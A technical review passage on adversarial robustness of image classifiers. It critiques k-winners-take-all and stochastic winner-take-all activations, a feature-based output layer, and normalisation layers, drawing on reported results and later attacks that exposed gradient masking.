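*Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* (2018) changes only the end of the network. It replaces the softmax with a function that infers an image's label from stored training images. For a single image, this amounts to a weighted average of their labels uᵢ:

u(x) = Σ wᵢ·uᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖²/s²).

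Here z and zᵢ are the features that the rest of the network computes for the new image and the stored images, and s sets how quickly a stored image's influence falls with distance. The weights are the same bump-shaped functions as in an RBF network, but they use distances between learned features instead of pixels, which avoids much of the difficulty Goodfellow and colleagues had with generalisation.

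In tests on CIFAR-10 with residual networks of 20 and 56 layers, the function reportedly raised the accuracy of PGD adversarial training by around 23% at different attack strengths. The function was added to adversarial training, so this result does not show that it can replace it. The new output layer also does not prevent small pixel changes from causing large changes in the features. A direct test would push an image's features towards those of stored images from another class, much as the successful attack on OpenMax did with logits.

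## Winner-take-all activation functions

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed the k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation function to destroy gradients deliberately, whereas saturating and quantised activation functions mostly masked them by accident. They doubted that anyone could eliminate adversarial examples from an accurate network, so they tried to make the examples hard to find. They reported that k-WTA increased robust accuracy both with and without adversarial training. A stronger attack then reduced robust accuracy to almost zero in both cases, so k-WTA had undone nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. A related design that selects winners at random has a reported robust accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10, but nobody appears to have published an independent attack designed for it.

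### Keeping the k largest values

ReLU treats each neuron separately. k-WTA compares all the neurons in a layer, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

Layers differ in size, so the user chooses a sparsity ratio γ instead of the number of winners k. A layer with N outputs has k = γN winners, rounded down. In a convolutional layer, all channels and positions compete together, so a layer with 65,536 outputs and γ = 0.1 has 6,553 winners. Finding the winners takes time proportional to N, as does applying ReLU.

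Nothing else in the network has to change. Training converges slowly when γ is 0.2 or less, so Xiao and colleagues started their standard-trained networks at γ = 0.2 and lowered it by 0.005 every two epochs until it reached 0.1.

### A six-neuron example

Suppose a layer has six neurons and k = 2. The next layer multiplies their outputs by 1, 1, −3, 2, 1 and 1 and adds them up to get g, where a positive g means "cat". For one image, the pre-activations are 2.00, 1.01, 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and −0.50. The activation keeps the two largest and sets the rest to zero, so g = 2.00 + 1.01 = 3.01.

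Now suppose brightening one pixel by s raises the second pre-activation by s and the third by 3s. With s = 0.01, the pre-activations become 1.02 and 1.03. The third neuron takes the second neuron's place, and g = 2.00 − 3·1.03 = −1.09, so the network classifies the image as "dog". In a ReLU network with the same weights, g would fall only from 1.51 to 1.43.

The swap occurs where the two pre-activations are equal. If neuron j replaces neuron i there, the output jumps by (wⱼ − wᵢ)·y*, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the neurons' outgoing weights and y* is their shared pre-activation. In the example, y* = 1.015, so the jump is −4·1.015 = −4.06. A smaller k makes jumps larger because the swaps then occur higher in the ranking, where y* is larger.

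Before the swap, the gradient does not reflect the jump. The third neuron outputs zero, so the slope of g with respect to the pixel is +1, and an attacker who wants to lower g will darken the pixel. The ReLU network's slope is 1 − 3·3 = −8, so an attacker using it will correctly brighten the pixel. But the jump also creates an adversarial example within 0.005 of the image, where the ReLU network still outputs "cat". So k-WTA can hide adversarial examples and create new ones at the same time.

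### Dense jumps and why training still works

Xiao and colleagues proved that jumps of this kind are common in a wide layer with random weights. Let A(Wx) be the set of winners when a layer with weights W receives the input x. Multiplying x by a positive number changes no ranking (if the layer has no constants), so only the part of a change that is perpendicular to x matters. Write d(x, x′) for the length of that part. Let m be the number of inputs and l the number of neurons. If

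l ≥ C·(m/(γβ))·log(m/(γβ))

for a large enough constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ,

A(Wx) ≠ A(Wx′) for every x′ with d(x, x′)²/‖x‖² ≥ β.

If the layer is wide enough, every input change above a certain relative size alters the set of winners. The proof relies on the neurons just above and just below the cut-off. When the input turns by a small angle, some of those above fall and some of those below rise, and the chance that none of them swap shrinks exponentially with γl.

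The theorem requires a layer far wider than those in real networks. For a CIFAR-10 image with m = 3,072 and a typical pixel value of 0.5, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a β of about 0.004. With γ = 0.1 and C = 1, the theorem then requires more than 120 million neurons, while the widest layers of the ResNet-18 network in the experiments have 65,536 outputs. The theorem also covers only a single layer before training. Xiao and colleagues' plots of the loss around test images, which show a jagged surface, are therefore better evidence for dense jumps.

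Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why training still works, even though an activation function that jumps when the input changes should also jump when the weights change. They prove in a second theorem that if no two training images point in exactly the same direction and the layer is wide enough, with high probability no two images share any winners. Training could then adjust the weights for each image almost independently. The loss is also a sum over many images, and a small weight update changes the winners for only a few of them, so the total changes smoothly.

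The second reason is more convincing. The formal version of the theorem assumes k stays fixed as the layer grows, so the share of winners shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.1, each image uses a tenth of the neurons, so at most ten images could have no winners in common, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues accept that winners overlap in practice and call the patterns weakly correlated. However, their plots show the training loss changing smoothly with the weights.

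### The reported results

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. The number after k-WTA is γ. MIM is a variant of PGD that accumulates momentum from earlier steps. The transfer examples come from a separate network, VGG19.

| Training | Activation | No attack | PGD | MIM | C-W | DeepFool | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
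| Standard | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.9 |
| Standard | k-WTA 0.2 | 91.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 47.8 | 66.8 |
| Standard | k-WTA 0.1 | 89.3 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 27.9 | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 71.0 |
| Adversarial | k-WTA 0.2 | 81.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 66.1 | 73.5 |
| Adversarial | k-WTA 0.1 | 78.9 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 73.4 |

Even if the reported results are taken at face value, k-WTA did not replace adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With standard training, it raised the lowest accuracy under any attack from 0% to 13.1%, far below the 43.6% of the adversarially trained ReLU network. It looked more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it raised the lowest accuracy by 7.1 points. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a k-WTA network with standard training kept 62.2% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while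 a ReLU network fell to 0%.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether transferred attacks did more damage than white-box attacks, a common sign of gradient masking, and found that they did not. They trained two copies of each network from different random starting weights and used one to attack the other. The transferred examples left the standard-trained k-WTA network with 71.2% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 67.2%. White-box attacks lowered accuracy more for both networks. The best tent network on MNIST had failed this check.

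Attackers had broken earlier defences by using smooth approximations in the backward pass, but Xiao and colleagues argued that this would not work against k-WTA. They knew of no smooth approximation to k-WTA, and an attacker would need one in every layer. A change of winners in an early layer changes the winners in every later layer, so the approximation errors would build up until the estimated gradient was useless.

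### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA as one of the thirteen defences they attacked because it took gradient masking to an extreme. They thought the original tests were too weak to support the claims. Those tests ran attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and no plot showed how accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, minimised the l2 norm of the perturbation, although the budget was set in the l∞ norm.

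The transfer test was also less demanding than it looked. Xiao and colleagues had described an attack transferred from an independently trained copy of the network as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues replied that two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start from different weights. They estimated that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

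They first ran PGD for 400 steps on the released networks. The loss fluctuated wildly without reliably rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit along a random direction. The gap stayed almost constant over a short distance, jumped to a new level, and stayed there until the next jump, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient measured only the slope of the current plateau, not the drop at its edge.

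To fix this, they averaged over a neighbourhood much wider than a plateau. At each of its 100 steps, the attack drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255, in pairs δ and −δ, and combined the results into one direction. Accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the standard-trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

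An attacker can estimate an average slope from differences in the function's values or by averaging its gradients at nearby points, and the two results differ when the function jumps. Tramèr and colleagues describe a black-box attack that uses differences in the loss, but the formula they print averages the gradients at the sampled points. In the six-neuron example, g is −1.09 when the pixel is 0.01 brighter and 3.00 when it is 0.01 darker. The difference gives a slope of (−1.09 − 3.00)/0.02, or about −205, which includes the jump. The gradients at the same two points are −9 and +1, and their average of −4 leaves the jump out. Both estimates correct the sign of the original gradient, so an attacker using either would brighten the pixel. If the function were flat between jumps, only the difference in values would work, because the gradients would be zero.

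This attack smooths the behaviour of the whole network by sampling inputs. It never approximates the activation function, so no errors build up from layer to layer. The argument about smooth approximations therefore doesn't apply to this attack, though the attack doesn't refute it. Tramèr and colleagues left readers the exercise of finding a smooth version of k-WTA that would allow an ordinary gradient attack.

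Croce and Hein also found k-WTA to be weak. They ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained k-WTA network, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. The gradient-free Square attack alone reduced it to 20.44%, but standard white-box attacks missed much of this weakness. The two versions of APGD left it at 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB, the minimum-norm attack, found no adversarial examples. Square beat every white-box attack by more than ten points, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

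*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) uses k-WTA to test a method for diagnosing weak attacks. On 100 test images, the original attack left 67% accuracy. The diagnosis found four faults: the loss was too noisy for single gradients to be reliable, the attack had not converged, it failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the change, and it returned its last point even if it had found an adversarial example earlier. The last fault is especially harmful when the loss has jumps, because one more step can undo a success. After corrections, including averaging over 2,000 random points, accuracy fell to 9%. Some warning signs remained, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

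### How k-WTA weakened adversarial training

The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues tried, close to the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA reduced the 43.6% to 0.16%, which is hardly better than having no adversarial training.

The likely reason is that the attack used during training, eight steps of PGD, was too weak. On a ReLU network, this attack usually finds images close to the worst within the perturbation budget. On a k-WTA network, it follows the gradient of one tiny region after another and ends up at a nearly arbitrary point. The network then learns to classify arbitrary nearby points correctly, which is much easier than resisting the worst one. A later test with the same kind of PGD makes the network look robust because it also fails to find the worst images.

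The same thing had happened to an earlier defence, thermometer encoding, which replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The original paper reported that adversarial training raised the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 80%. Athalye and colleagues found that the encoding added little robustness by itself, and that a network trained with both the encoding and adversarial training was less robust than one trained with adversarial training alone.

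Training against a stronger attack might restore the lost robustness, but would take far more computation. Eight steps with 20,000 samples each would require 160,000 passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for ordinary adversarial training. Using 2,000 samples, as in the later test, would still require 16,000. Nobody seems to have tried it, so it is unknown whether a k-WTA network trained this way would match a ReLU network.

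### Attacks without access to the weights

A defence that fails against white-box attacks could still help if the attacker cannot see the weights. In the original results, k-WTA reached 62.6% accuracy on adversarial examples generated using VGG19, compared with 18.9% for ReLU.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested this with an attacker who has some or all of the training images and can obtain the defended network's labels for them. The attacker trains a substitute network on those labels to imitate the defended network, then runs white-box attacks on the substitute. The researchers tried six ways of generating adversarial examples and varied the attacker's share of the training images from 1% to 100%. None of the networks was adversarially trained.

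In almost every test on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), k-WTA was about as accurate as an undefended network under attack, or slightly less so. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the small deficit on CIFAR-10 to a difference in software that also lowered k-WTA's accuracy on ordinary images. The overall result did not surprise them, because if a new activation function barely changes how a network behaves on ordinary images, a substitute network can learn that behaviour just as easily, and examples that fool the substitute should transfer just as well.

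### Choosing the winners at random

Local winner-take-all (LWTA) is an older activation function, related to k-WTA, that divides a layer into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Xiao and colleagues found it less robust than k-WTA at the same sparsity. With standard training and γ = 0.1, LWTA kept 3.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, made the competition random. They took the idea from neuroscience, where the same stimulus can activate different neurons on different occasions. If the units in a block have pre-activations h₁, …, h_U, unit u wins with probability

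p_u = exp(h_u) / Σ exp(h_v), summed over all units v in the block.

The winning unit passes on its pre-activation and the others output zero. In a block of two units with pre-activations 1.2 and 0.6, the output is (1.2, 0) about 65% of the time and (0, 0.6) about 35% of the time. In a convolutional layer, whole channels compete on the sum of their values over all positions, and the losing channels output zero everywhere. The same image can therefore take a different path through the network on each run.

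Gradients cannot pass through a random choice, so training uses a smooth approximation that gives each unit a fractional weight. The loss includes a term that pushes the units' probabilities of winning towards equality, which discourages the network from always selecting the same units.

This first version also learned which connections to keep and, in some networks, used error-correcting codes for the class labels. On MNIST, one network without these codes kept 93.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 92.5% for an adversarially trained network that used Mądry and colleagues' design and had ten times as many parameters. The tests followed the set-up of an earlier defence based on error-correcting codes, which was a poor model because Tramèr and colleagues had broken that defence too.

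### The reported 82.6% under AutoAttack

*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) combined random winners with PGD adversarial training in a 34-layer wide residual network, where the channels of a block compete separately at each position. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns are for APGD with each gradient averaged over 20 runs (expectation over transformation).

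| Width factor | ReLU, no attack | ReLU, PGD | LWTA, no attack | LWTA, PGD | LWTA, AutoAttack | LWTA, averaged APGD | LWTA, averaged APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04 | 49.24 | 87.00 | 81.87 | 74.71 | 79.67 | 76.15 |
| 5 | 83.95 | 54.36 | 91.88 | 83.40 | 81.22 | 81.67 | 77.65 |
| 10 | 85.41 | 55.78 | 92.26 | 84.30 | 82.60 | 82.55 | 79.00 |

The best competing result the paper listed was 65.88%, from a network trained on extra data, so random winners appeared to add almost 17 points. But in the paper's own tests, APGD-DLR with averaged gradients reduced the widest network's accuracy to 79.00%, below the headline figure from AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack runs four attacks. The unaveraged gradients had therefore weakened AutoAttack, and that network's robust accuracy is at most about 79%.

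Randomness makes such a figure hard to interpret, because the network has no fixed answer for an image. Panousis and colleagues classified each image with a single random draw. An altered image that gets the correct label 95% of the time will usually count as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in another randomised defence, which misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat it by resubmitting an image until the network erred.

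Chance errors can make a randomised network look less robust than it is, and noisy gradients can make it look more robust. Croce and Hein therefore changed AutoAttack for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients in each APGD step, made Square accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs, and repeated the evaluation five times. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can restore the correct label. With these changes, they measured lower accuracy than originally reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, and the difference was more than ten points in seven of them. Panousis and colleagues adopted the averaged gradients but report no result for the averaged version of Square.

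Even averaged gradients may miss part of the effect of changing a pixel, because the change alters both the winners' values and each unit's chance of winning. In the block with pre-activations 1.2 and 0.6, the second unit's average output is 0.35·0.6 = 0.21. Raising the first pre-activation makes the second unit win less often, so this average falls at a rate of 0.14. But in any single run, the second unit outputs either 0.6 or 0, and a small change to the first pre-activation affects neither value. If the attack treats the drawn winners as fixed, its gradient for this effect is zero in every run, so averaging more runs will not help. The first LWTA paper used the smooth approximation only in training and drew actual winners when classifying, so its attacks may have had this problem. The second paper's attacks may have had it too.

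The high accuracy on unaltered images is another reason for caution. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, but the widest LWTA network reached 92.26%, almost seven points above the ReLU network trained the same way. The activation function could be better, but it could also be that the training attack rarely found harmful perturbations.

*Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the AutoAttack results as state of the art, but it lists the networks as "ours" and adds no independent test. A suitable adaptive attack would use the winning probabilities in the backward pass, as training does, and average over many more than 20 draws. The tester could also average the network's predictions over hundreds of draws, which would make them nearly deterministic, and attack the average.

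*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test of whether any such attack is strong enough. The tester modifies the network so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack on it. If the attack fails there, it is too weak for its failure on the original network to count as evidence of robustness. This test could have exposed weak evaluations in eleven of thirteen published defences that others later broke.

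## Normalisation layers and adversarial vulnerability

Batch normalisation is already part of most image classifiers, and the usual proposal for improving robustness is to remove or replace it. It makes networks easier to train and often slightly more accurate, and Rozsa and Boult's tent activation functions depend on it. However, it also makes standard-trained networks easier to attack. Removing it helps mostly against very small perturbations, so it does not come close to replacing adversarial training. Removal may be more useful within adversarial training, where it mainly preserves accuracy on unaltered images.

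### Batch normalisation in training and at test time

Batch normalisation treats each neuron separately, or each channel in a convolutional layer. In training, it takes the pre-activations h of one neuron over a batch of images, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each h with

ĥ = γ·(h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β.

The network learns γ and β, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, a prediction should not depend on which other images are in the batch, so the layer uses stored averages μ̂ and σ̂² in the same formula. It builds these up during training by updating them after every batch:

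μ̂ ← (1 − τ)·μ̂ + τ·μ, σ̂² ← (1 − τ)·σ̂² + τ·σ²,

where τ is a small number that sets how quickly old batches fade.

When a batch normalisation layer uses a fixed mean and variance, it multiplies any change in the pre-activation by |γ|/√(σ̂² + c), where γ is the learned scale, σ̂² is the stored variance and c is a small constant. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri, 2025) gives this factor as the layer's Lipschitz constant. A small stored variance therefore makes the layer very sensitive. If γ = 1, σ̂² = 0.01 and c is negligible, the layer magnifies every change tenfold.

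Suppose one neuron has a pre-activation of +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, a second has +0.1 and −0.1, and the network adds the two to get its score, with a positive score meaning "cat". An attacker can shift each pre-activation by 0.2. Without normalisation, the attack lowers a cat's score from 2.1 to 1.7, so the network still classifies it correctly. If cats and dogs are equally common, batch normalisation stores means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.01, so it divides the first pre-activation by 2 and the second by 0.1. Both are then +1 for a cat, but the same attack now shifts the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. The cat's score falls from 2 to −0.1, and the network classifies it as a dog.

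The next layer could undo this by giving the second neuron a weight 20 times smaller than the first neuron's. When batch normalisation directly follows a weighted sum, an engineer can merge the stored averages into the weights after training. The resulting network has no batch normalisation but computes the same function, so it has the same adversarial examples. As with tent activations, any effect on robustness must therefore come from what the network learns in training.

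### Robustness with and without batch normalisation

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained pairs of networks, one with batch normalisation and one without, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. They used VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and a wide residual network. The residual network needed an initialisation scheme called Fixup to train without batch normalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

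| Network | Batch normalisation | No attack | Random noise | PGD l∞ | PGD l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | no | 92.60 | 83.6 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| VGG8, SVHN | yes | 94.46 | 78.1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | no | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | no (Fixup) | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | yes | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 | 8.3 |

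Batch normalisation raised accuracy on unperturbed images by one or two points. Under l∞ PGD attack, it lowered accuracy by about 17 points in the VGG networks and 5 in the wide residual network. On ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues compared four pairs of pretrained VGG networks and found that batch normalisation reduced top-five accuracy on attacked images by 8.5 to 11 points and top-one accuracy by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

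Other design choices can matter more than batch normalisation. The wide residual network without batch normalisation was less robust than VGG8 with it. Depth matters too, since VGG13 without batch normalisation kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD, about the same as VGG8 with it in the same experiment.

Galloway and colleagues' perturbation budget was probably much smaller than it looks. They rescaled the images to unit variance and then set a budget of 0.03. If this budget applied to the rescaled values, it was only about 2/255 on CIFAR-10's original pixel scale. That would explain how a standard-trained network kept 52.9% accuracy, when Xiao and colleagues' standard-trained ReLU network fell to 0% at 0.031. Galloway and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation.

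Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also found that batch normalisation reduced robustness at an l∞ budget of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 kept 49.33% accuracy under PGD without batch normalisation and 36.37% with it. On ImageNet, the figures were 2.17% and 0.53%, so there was almost no robustness in either case, even at an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

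Neither group reports results for AutoAttack, which would probably lower all of these figures. It is less likely to reverse the comparison, because Benz and colleagues found nearly the same differences with the Carlini-Wagner attack as with PGD. They also compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and found that the two were more similar in networks without batch normalisation. PGD should therefore work at least as well on those networks, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their higher accuracy.

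### Stored statistics and RobustNorm

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the averages that batch normalisation stores during training. These averages come from unaltered images, so they no longer fit when an attack shifts the pre-activations. Awais et al. tested this by replacing the stored averages with the mean and variance of the attacked batch, without retraining. Accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10, from 7.7% to 69.3% on MNIST and from 4.4% to 19.0% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

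The shifts were similar from one attacked batch to the next, so subtracting the batch's own mean removes the part that its images share. This defence may work only against an attacker who does not expect it. Awais and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attack after changing the averages. An attacker could also submit one altered image among 127 unaltered ones. That would hardly move the batch mean, so most of the benefit should disappear.

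Batch statistics are also impractical when images arrive one at a time. Awais and colleagues therefore proposed RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

ĥ = (h − μ)/rᵖ,

where r is the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch. They set p = 0.2 because training then converged fastest, and offered a version with a stored mean for small batches. On CIFAR-10, RobustNorm raised the accuracy of a standard-trained ResNet-38 under PGD from 20.80% to 72.28%. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-18 from 4.4% to 20.5%, and accuracy without an attack fell by only 1.3 points.

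RobustNorm also changes the magnification, so its results do not show that stored averages were the problem. In the two-neuron example, the neurons' ranges are 4 and 0.2. RobustNorm divides the second neuron by 0.2^0.2 = 0.72, which magnifies its changes by 1.4 instead of 10. The attacked cat then scores about 1.2 and is still classified as a cat.

Awais and colleagues report no test of these gains against strong attacks such as AutoAttack or an attack designed for RobustNorm. The ResNet-38's accuracy was 29.17% under Carlini-Wagner, 43 points lower than under PGD. Carlini-Wagner may have changed the inputs more, but the gap could also mean that PGD missed many adversarial examples. A later published version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, more modestly calls RobustNorm "first steps towards a solution".

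### Fragile but predictive features

Benz and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the kind of features a network learns. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is also robust if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

In the two-neuron example, the attack lowers the first neuron's average from 2 to 1.8, so that neuron is robust. The second neuron's average changes sign, from 0.1 to −0.1, so that neuron is useful but fragile. Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on fragile features.

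One of their experiments distinguishes this explanation from the one based on stored averages. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance over all the neurons in a layer for a single image, instance normalisation over one channel of one image, and group normalisation over a group of channels in one image. None of them stores averages, so if stored averages caused the vulnerability, networks with these layers should be about as robust as networks without normalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without an attack and then under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25.

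| Normalisation | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89 / 34.02 | 92.15 / 29.24 | 71.60 / 28.00 |
| Batch | 93.70 / 28.61 | 95.60 / 9.15 | 76.54 / 19.50 |
| Layer | 92.51 / 28.92 | 90.37 / 7.24 | 71.08 / 17.38 |
| Group | 92.83 / 26.73 | 92.61 / 6.43 | 74.69 / 20.34 |
| Instance | 90.73 / 13.44 | 93.40 / 10.80 | 67.97 / 13.65 |

Every kind of normalisation reduced robustness, so stored averages cannot be the main cause. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the vulnerability either, because layer normalisation lowered both the accuracy and the robustness of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Awais and colleagues had found a smaller and partly opposite effect. Their ResNet-20 kept 30.1% accuracy under PGD with layer normalisation, 29.0% with no normalisation and 23.8% with batch normalisation. But their network without normalisation is a poor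 baseline, because it reached only 82.9% accuracy on unaltered images, nine points below the one with batch normalisation.

Benz and colleagues then tested the fragile-feature explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 whose labels only fragile features could predict. With batch normalisation, the network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, but without it the network never did better than chance. In another version, each image's robust features pointed to one class and its fragile features to a different one. Both networks initially relied on the robust features, and the one without batch normalisation continued to do so. The other network's agreement with the robust features peaked at about 80%, but it later unlearned most of them and switched to the fragile ones.

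This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, though it probably overstates the difference on ordinary images. Networks without batch normalisation are also easy to fool on ordinary images, so they must learn some fragile features from them. Their failure on the artificial data may partly be due to slow training, since both networks used the same settings and unnormalised networks often need a lower learning rate.

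Batch normalisation makes fragile features easier to learn, possibly by magnifying them. Dividing by a small standard deviation raises a weak feature to the same scale as a strong one, as in the two-neuron example, and so gives it more influence early in training. But layer normalisation reduced robustness about as much, even though it divides all neurons in a layer by the same number and so does not raise weak ones relative to strong ones. Magnifying weak neurons is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

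Adversarial examples made on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with batch normalisation fooled six other networks 71.4% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% for examples made on one without it. Testing a defence with transfer attacks from a normalised network may therefore understate how vulnerable the defence is.

### Sensitivity that grows exponentially with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that magnification can compound from layer to layer even if the weights magnify nothing. They represent a batch as a matrix X with one row per image and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix and then divides every column by its length. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect, and there is no activation function.

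A case with two images and two features shows the mechanism. Let a and b be the two columns, each of length 1, and let every layer rotate by 30 degrees:

a → 0.87a + 0.5b, b → −0.5a + 0.87b.

Each layer then divides each result by its length. If a and b are identical, they remain identical in every layer. If they differ by a small angle, each layer doubles the tangent of that angle, so an angle of a millionth of a radian grows to about 46 degrees after 20 layers. Without the division, the rotations would never enlarge a change.

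The general proof uses the same contrast. A matrix is rank-deficient if one of its columns is a combination of the others, and it stays so through all the layers. A nearby matrix with full rank can drift far away from it. The theorem on the adversarial radius says that for every depth m there are orthogonal weights, a final linear readout of length 1 with score s, and two inputs such that

s(X_clean) ≥ κ, s(X_adv) ≤ −κ, ‖X_adv − X_clean‖ ≤ A·e^(−Bm),

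where κ, A and B are positive and do not depend on depth. The clean input thus has a fixed margin, but the distance to an adversarial example shrinks exponentially as layers are added. This is stronger than showing that a Lipschitz bound is large. Soleymani and colleagues extend the exponential growth in sensitivity to layers that also subtract the mean and to networks with ReLU.

The theorem is much less informative about trained networks, because it shows only that bad weights exist, and training may never produce them. When Soleymani and colleagues built such a network, the chosen pair of inputs separated exponentially, but random pairs of nearby inputs hardly separated at all. Attackers look for the worst pair, though, so the behaviour of random pairs does not by itself make the result harmless.

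A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes each layer normalises using the current batch's statistics. A deployed network normally uses stored averages, so each normalisation layer multiplies by fixed numbers and the mechanism in the proof is absent. The theorem also assumes the attacker can change the whole batch.

Soleymani and colleagues tested trained networks with random noise instead of adversarial attacks. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, ordinary pixel noise did much more damage than noise of the same overall strength that changed only an image's singular values (the strengths of the row-and-column patterns that make it up). Changing the singular values adds no new patterns to the image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation lost accuracy more abruptly as noise grew than matched networks without it.

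This agrees with the theory only loosely. The theorem is about the rank of a batch in which each image is a single row, whereas the experiment looked at one image treated as a grid of pixels. Noise that shifted whole rows or columns often lowered an image's effective rank or left it unchanged, but was more harmful than noise in the singular values. Departing from the image's existing patterns seems to matter more than raising its rank. The result does not explain the successful attacks that Galloway and colleagues measured.

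### Shrinkage estimates of the batch statistics

Ivolgina and colleagues tried to improve the mean and variance instead of removing the layer. They used James-Stein shrinkage, a statistical method that estimates many quantities at once and pulls the estimates towards a common value. This adds some bias but reduces the total squared error. For C channels with n values each, their estimates are

μ′ = (1 − (C − 2)·s²/‖μ‖²)·μ,

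σᵢ²′ = n/(n + 1)·σᵢ² + k·V,

where μ is the vector of channel means, s² their estimated variance, V the geometric mean of the channel variances, and k a constant of at most about 4/n.

They proved that these estimates have a smaller expected squared error than the usual ones, even when noise corrupts the data. Their theorems treat an attack as zero-mean random noise that is independent of the image. FGSM and PGD compute the change from the image and the network, so the theorems do not cover them. The theorems also concern errors in the estimated mean and variance, not classification errors.

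In the experiments, a standard-trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32 kept 27.46% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, compared with 0.08% for ordinary batch normalisation. Under FGSM, the figures were 42.72% and 0.26%. An older method by Khoshsirat and Kambhamettu, which applies the formula for the mean to the variance as well, reached 28.36% under PGD. Ivolgina and colleagues consider that method theoretically flawed, yet it scored slightly higher, so the gain probably didn't come from using the correct statistics.

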